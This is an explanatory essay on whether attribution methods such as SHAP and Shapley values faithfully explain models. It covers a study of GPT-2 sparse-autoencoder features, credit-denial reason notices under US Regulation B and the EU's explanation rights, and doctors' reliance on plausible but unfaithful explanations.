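Researchers can also apply attribution to activations, the numbers a language model computes between reading a text and generating its answer. Individual activations are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites them as a combination of many internal features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as praise or illness. Unlike the inputs in a patient's record, these features are learned by the autoencoder, and people have to work out what they mean.

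In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP scores for a language model's internal features match the features' effects. They used short movie reviews and GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the internal features whether a review is positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction.

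They then changed the features directly, either raising a feature's activation (steering) or setting it to zero (ablation). They measured how much this shifted the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP score correlated only weakly with the size of the steering effect (0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a probe with a small neural network). The correlations for direction, meaning whether raising the feature made the model more or less positive, were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was reliably different from zero.

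The failure on direction may be due more to averaging than to SHAP. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 scored reviews and in 100 comparison reviews. Both sets came from a random split of the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The probe's weights alone tracked direction, with a correlation of 0.410. Scores for individual reviews matched direction better than average scores did, but still weakly, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

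The SHAP scores also describe the probe, but they are compared with effects on the language model. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately to learn whether the scores show what influences the language model. But a score could be perfectly faithful to the probe and still fail this test if the probe relied on features that the language model barely uses.

SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much more closely than with the measured effects. For the neural-network probe, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Even if all three methods rank the same internal feature first, a developer would therefore still have to change that feature and check the effect on the language model.

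## Reasons given to loan applicants and clinicians

A misleading top factor does harm when someone acts on it. A rejected borrower may work on the wrong part of her credit record, and a doctor may trust a poor risk model because its explanation matches her medical training. Lending is the clearer case, because US law requires lenders to give reasons and sets a standard for how accurate those reasons must be.

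### The duty to give the principal reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, a US lender that turns down an applicant must tell her the principal reasons or let her know that she can ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses a higher limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, which includes sample letters. The sample denial letter has a section headed "Principal Reason(s)", where the lender in effect gives a short list of top factors.

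The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan, and the interpretation gives "age of automobile" as an example.

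Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness, and the text supports them. A lender can't satisfy it with a plausible reason that it didn't use. The instructions for the sample letters, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, describe a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies. That lender must write "insufficient bank references" rather than tick "insufficient credit references", the closest reason on the form.

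The standard is loose in other ways. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, though the bureau considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders can also choose how they select reasons. One acceptable method names the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average among people who only just passed. Another uses the average among all applicants. Any method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

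Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard that adds up points. A model with interactions has no such separate scores, so it is unclear what a newer method's results should be similar to.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes for the notices. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. This works only if a lender can't hide a decision based on race behind a harmless reason. The notices should also show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their applications or correct errors in their records.

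### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons for decisions made by complex algorithms, as they must for any other decision. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender using artificial intelligence may not rely on the checklist in the sample letters if the reasons listed there don't specifically and accurately state the lender's principal reasons.

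The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it gave general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, but made no specific argument against either circular. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The bureau also announced that it was cutting back its enforcement, which may affect applicants more than the loss of the circulars.

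The circulars interpreted a notice duty that exists without them. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 amended other parts of Regulation B. According to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), it changed the provisions on disparate impact (policies that disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it), on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programs. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice duty in place. Two organizations sued over the rule in October 2026, and their complaint concerns the same three subjects, according to Legal 500's summary in *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

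### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo propose using Shapley values to pick the reasons given to applicants. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure. It starts from a reference applicant whom the model would approve. Closely correlated inputs are grouped, and a Shapley value is calculated for each group by replacing removed inputs with the reference applicant's. The lender then names the groups with the largest Shapley values. Apart from the grouping and the use of log-odds, this is the calculation that gave 12, 9 and 9 for the three-factor model.

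They tested it on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers with ten inputs each. A neural network estimated the probability that a customer would default within 18 months, and they assumed that the lender refuses anyone above 25 percent. For six of the inputs, they built the network so that its estimate could only move in the direction a lender would expect, for example never falling as missed payments increase. This prevents notices that give too few missed payments as a reason for refusal. The constraint didn't make the predictions worse. On new data, the constrained network gave a defaulter a higher estimate than a non-defaulter 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for an unconstrained one.

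Nair and colleagues explain why two applicants, here called A and B, were refused. Applicant A has an estimated default risk of 29.4 percent and Applicant B has one of 85.8 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the reference applicant. The scores are in log-odds. An inquiry is a lender's check of the person's credit record, and utilization concerns how many accounts have used over half their limit.

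| Group of inputs | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Time since first credit product | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Total | 3.24 | 5.91 |

A notice with two reasons would list a short credit history and inquiries for Applicant A, and missed payments and a short credit history for Applicant B. Without the grouping, Applicant B's two highest-scoring features would be the number of accounts at least 30 days late and the total amount past due. His notice would then list the same problem twice and leave out his short credit history.

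*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that if a group of entries about credit cards has the top score, the lender still doesn't know whether to name the high utilization, the high balance or the low limit. Grouping also changes the Shapley values, as it did in the three-factor model. Applicant B's two balance entries have scores that add up to −0.17 when calculated separately, but they score −0.33 as a group.

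A larger problem for Applicant A is that the scores divide up the 3.24 log-odds units between her and a very safe customer, although she missed approval by only 0.22. The cutoff of 25 percent risk is −1.10 in log-odds, and hers is −0.88. Her three inquiries in the past year account for 1.01 units. The effect of inquiries in this network is nearly linear, so each adds about 0.34. With one fewer, her risk would have been roughly 23 percent, and she would probably have got the card. Her notice would instead list the length of her credit history first, which she can increase only by waiting.

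Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line for this kind of reason, and the procedure allows it. Nair and colleagues themselves consider using the nearest approved profile, but they worry that the approval line is only an estimate and that a lender would struggle to justify a different reference for every customer.

### A notice that omits the most useful corrections

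Choosing a better reference doesn't determine how to treat interactions between factors. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a hypothetical applicant who has a short credit history, high utilization, a delinquency (a missed payment) and several inquiries. The delinquency adds 3 to her log-odds of default and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and high utilization add 4, but only when they occur together.

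The applicant's log-odds are 9.5 above the reference. Utilization and credit history interact to contribute 4 of this, which is split equally between them, so each has a Shapley value of 2. The delinquency has a value of 3 and the inquiries 2.5, so a notice with two reasons lists those. Yet correcting either utilization or credit history alone would lower her log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice.

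Suppose also the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference, a limit added here for illustration. The middle column of the table shows what each correction would do. The last column shows a second model, in which the penalty of 4 applies if *either* the history or the utilization is bad. This model is based on a counter-case that Shanklin and colleagues raise.

| Entries corrected | Penalty needs both problems | Penalty needs only one |
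|---|---|---|
| none | 9.5, refused | 9.5, refused |
| credit history | 5.5, approved | 9.5, refused |
| utilization | 5.5, approved | 9.5, refused |
| credit history and utilization | 5.5, approved | 5.5, approved |
| delinquency | 6.5, refused | 6.5, refused |
| inquiries | 7, refused | 7, refused |
| delinquency and inquiries | 4, approved | 4, approved |

If the penalty applies only when both problems are present and the utilization figure is a reporting error, the applicant could get the loan by having that figure corrected. The notice gives her no reason to check it, so she might successfully dispute the delinquency instead and be refused again.

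Occlusion, which ranks the factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve, is a remedy for only one of the two models. For the model in the middle column, it puts credit history and utilization first with 4 each. For the other model, correcting only one of them leaves the penalty in place, so both score 0 and the notice could never mention them, although correcting both would get the applicant approved. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 for both models, so the lender can't tell from them which case applies.

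Shanklin and colleagues don't claim that the Shapley ranking breaks the law or propose a rule to replace it. Dividing the 4 avoids counting it twice, which makes sense if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. But neither the regulation nor its interpretation defines the phrase that way, and the purpose of helping applicants find errors counts against that reading.

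The example depends on the notice being short. Four reasons would cover all four problems, and the official interpretation allows four, but the difficulty would return with a real model, which has more factors. A lender could avoid it more reliably by testing corrections one at a time and in pairs before writing the notice, which takes only ten runs of the model for four factors. Depending on the results, the lender could then write "high utilization together with a short credit history; correcting either would have changed the decision", or "correcting both". The regulation doesn't require this much detail, and a notice that listed only the two reasons would be the same in both cases.

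### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, about a customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complicated formula does not satisfy this right, but it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result.

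That kind of explanation would have shown the applicant with the misreported utilization which entry to check. In the model where either problem triggers the penalty, the explanation would reveal the problem only if the company also changed both entries at once.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring. It applies where other EU law doesn't already grant one. The person affected can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. As with "principal reasons", somebody has to decide what makes an element a main one when several act together.

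### Doctors who judge a model by its explanation

An applicant can at least compare the notice with her own credit record. A doctor who sees "top factor: smoking history" can compare it with medical knowledge, but that only tells her whether the explanation is plausible, not whether the model used that factor. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether doctors distinguish between the two.

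In one study, 22 doctors and 22 computer science students imagined advising an organization on which image-recognition models to adopt. In the medical task, the models distinguished pneumonia from pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) on chest X-rays. Participants saw four X-rays, each supposedly classified by a different model, and were told that all the models were 97 percent accurate. Each X-ray came with an explanation that highlighted part of the image and a score for the explanation's faithfulness. The score represented the share of slightly altered images on which the explanation would correctly, or almost correctly, predict the model's output.

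The researchers invented the models and explanations, so they could combine them freely. The highlighted area either made medical sense or was clearly irrelevant, and the faithfulness score was very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants rated each model on a five-point scale from "reject" to "recommend".

The doctors' ratings depended on whether the highlighted area made medical sense, not on the faithfulness score beside it. The students, who couldn't read the X-rays, tended to rely on the score, although some results for non-experts were not statistically significant.

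A second task makes it unlikely that this is peculiar to doctors. Han and colleagues taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The students, who were now the experts, gave ratings that followed what they had learned, while the doctors tended to follow the score. When both groups learned to tell monarchs from a similar species, both behaved like experts.

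Han and colleagues describe the experts' behaviour as a bias, which is only partly fair. If a faithful explanation shows that a model relies on an irrelevant corner of the X-ray, a doctor should use her medical knowledge and has good reason to reject the model, whatever its accuracy. It is a mistake to judge the model this way when the faithfulness score is 0.05, because the explanation then shows almost nothing about the model. She should rely on the 97 percent accuracy instead, whether or not the highlighted region makes medical sense. The students also made a mistake if they rejected a model because of a low score, since the score rated the explanation and not the model.

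The study is small, and it measured doctors' willingness to recommend a model rather than their performance at work, so it can't show whether explanations make their diagnoses more accurate or help them catch a model's errors. But the doctors saw an explicit number for faithfulness, a warning which the hospital's screen doesn't show, and it had little influence on them. Without the number, they would have had even less chance of noticing an unfaithful explanation.

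### Explanations or validation

These results could suggest that hospitals should stop showing explanations and put the effort into validating models by comparing their predictions with what later happened to patients. Validation is a more direct way than explanation to decide whether to adopt a model, which was the question in Han and colleagues' study. It needs no assumptions about removed inputs or references, and its result doesn't depend on whether a highlight happens to look right.

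Validation can also miss problems. A model might score 97 percent because the X-rays of pneumonia patients at one hospital carry a small printed mark, then fail at a hospital that doesn't print one. A test at the second hospital would expose this, but only once somebody thought to run it. An explanation that highlighted the mark could prompt the test much earlier. The explanation doesn't have to be very faithful for this purpose, because the test will show whether the suspicion was right. In the study by Okeson and colleagues, the developer who found implausible blood pressures used a ranking this way, as a hint about where to look.

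An explanation that looks right is more dangerous than one that looks wrong, because if nobody runs a test, false reassurance can put a bad model into use, while a false alarm only wastes some time. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study seemed vulnerable to false reassurance, since a sensible highlight raised their opinion of a model even when the faithfulness score was close to zero. A hospital could reasonably let explanations raise doubts about a model but not count them as evidence in its favour.

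For a single decision, though, validation is no substitute for an explanation. A lender may know from thousands of past loans that its model predicts defaults well, but that does not help an applicant if the model correctly processed a record that misstated her credit utilization. She is the person most likely to recognize the error, but she will look for it only if the notice mentions utilization.
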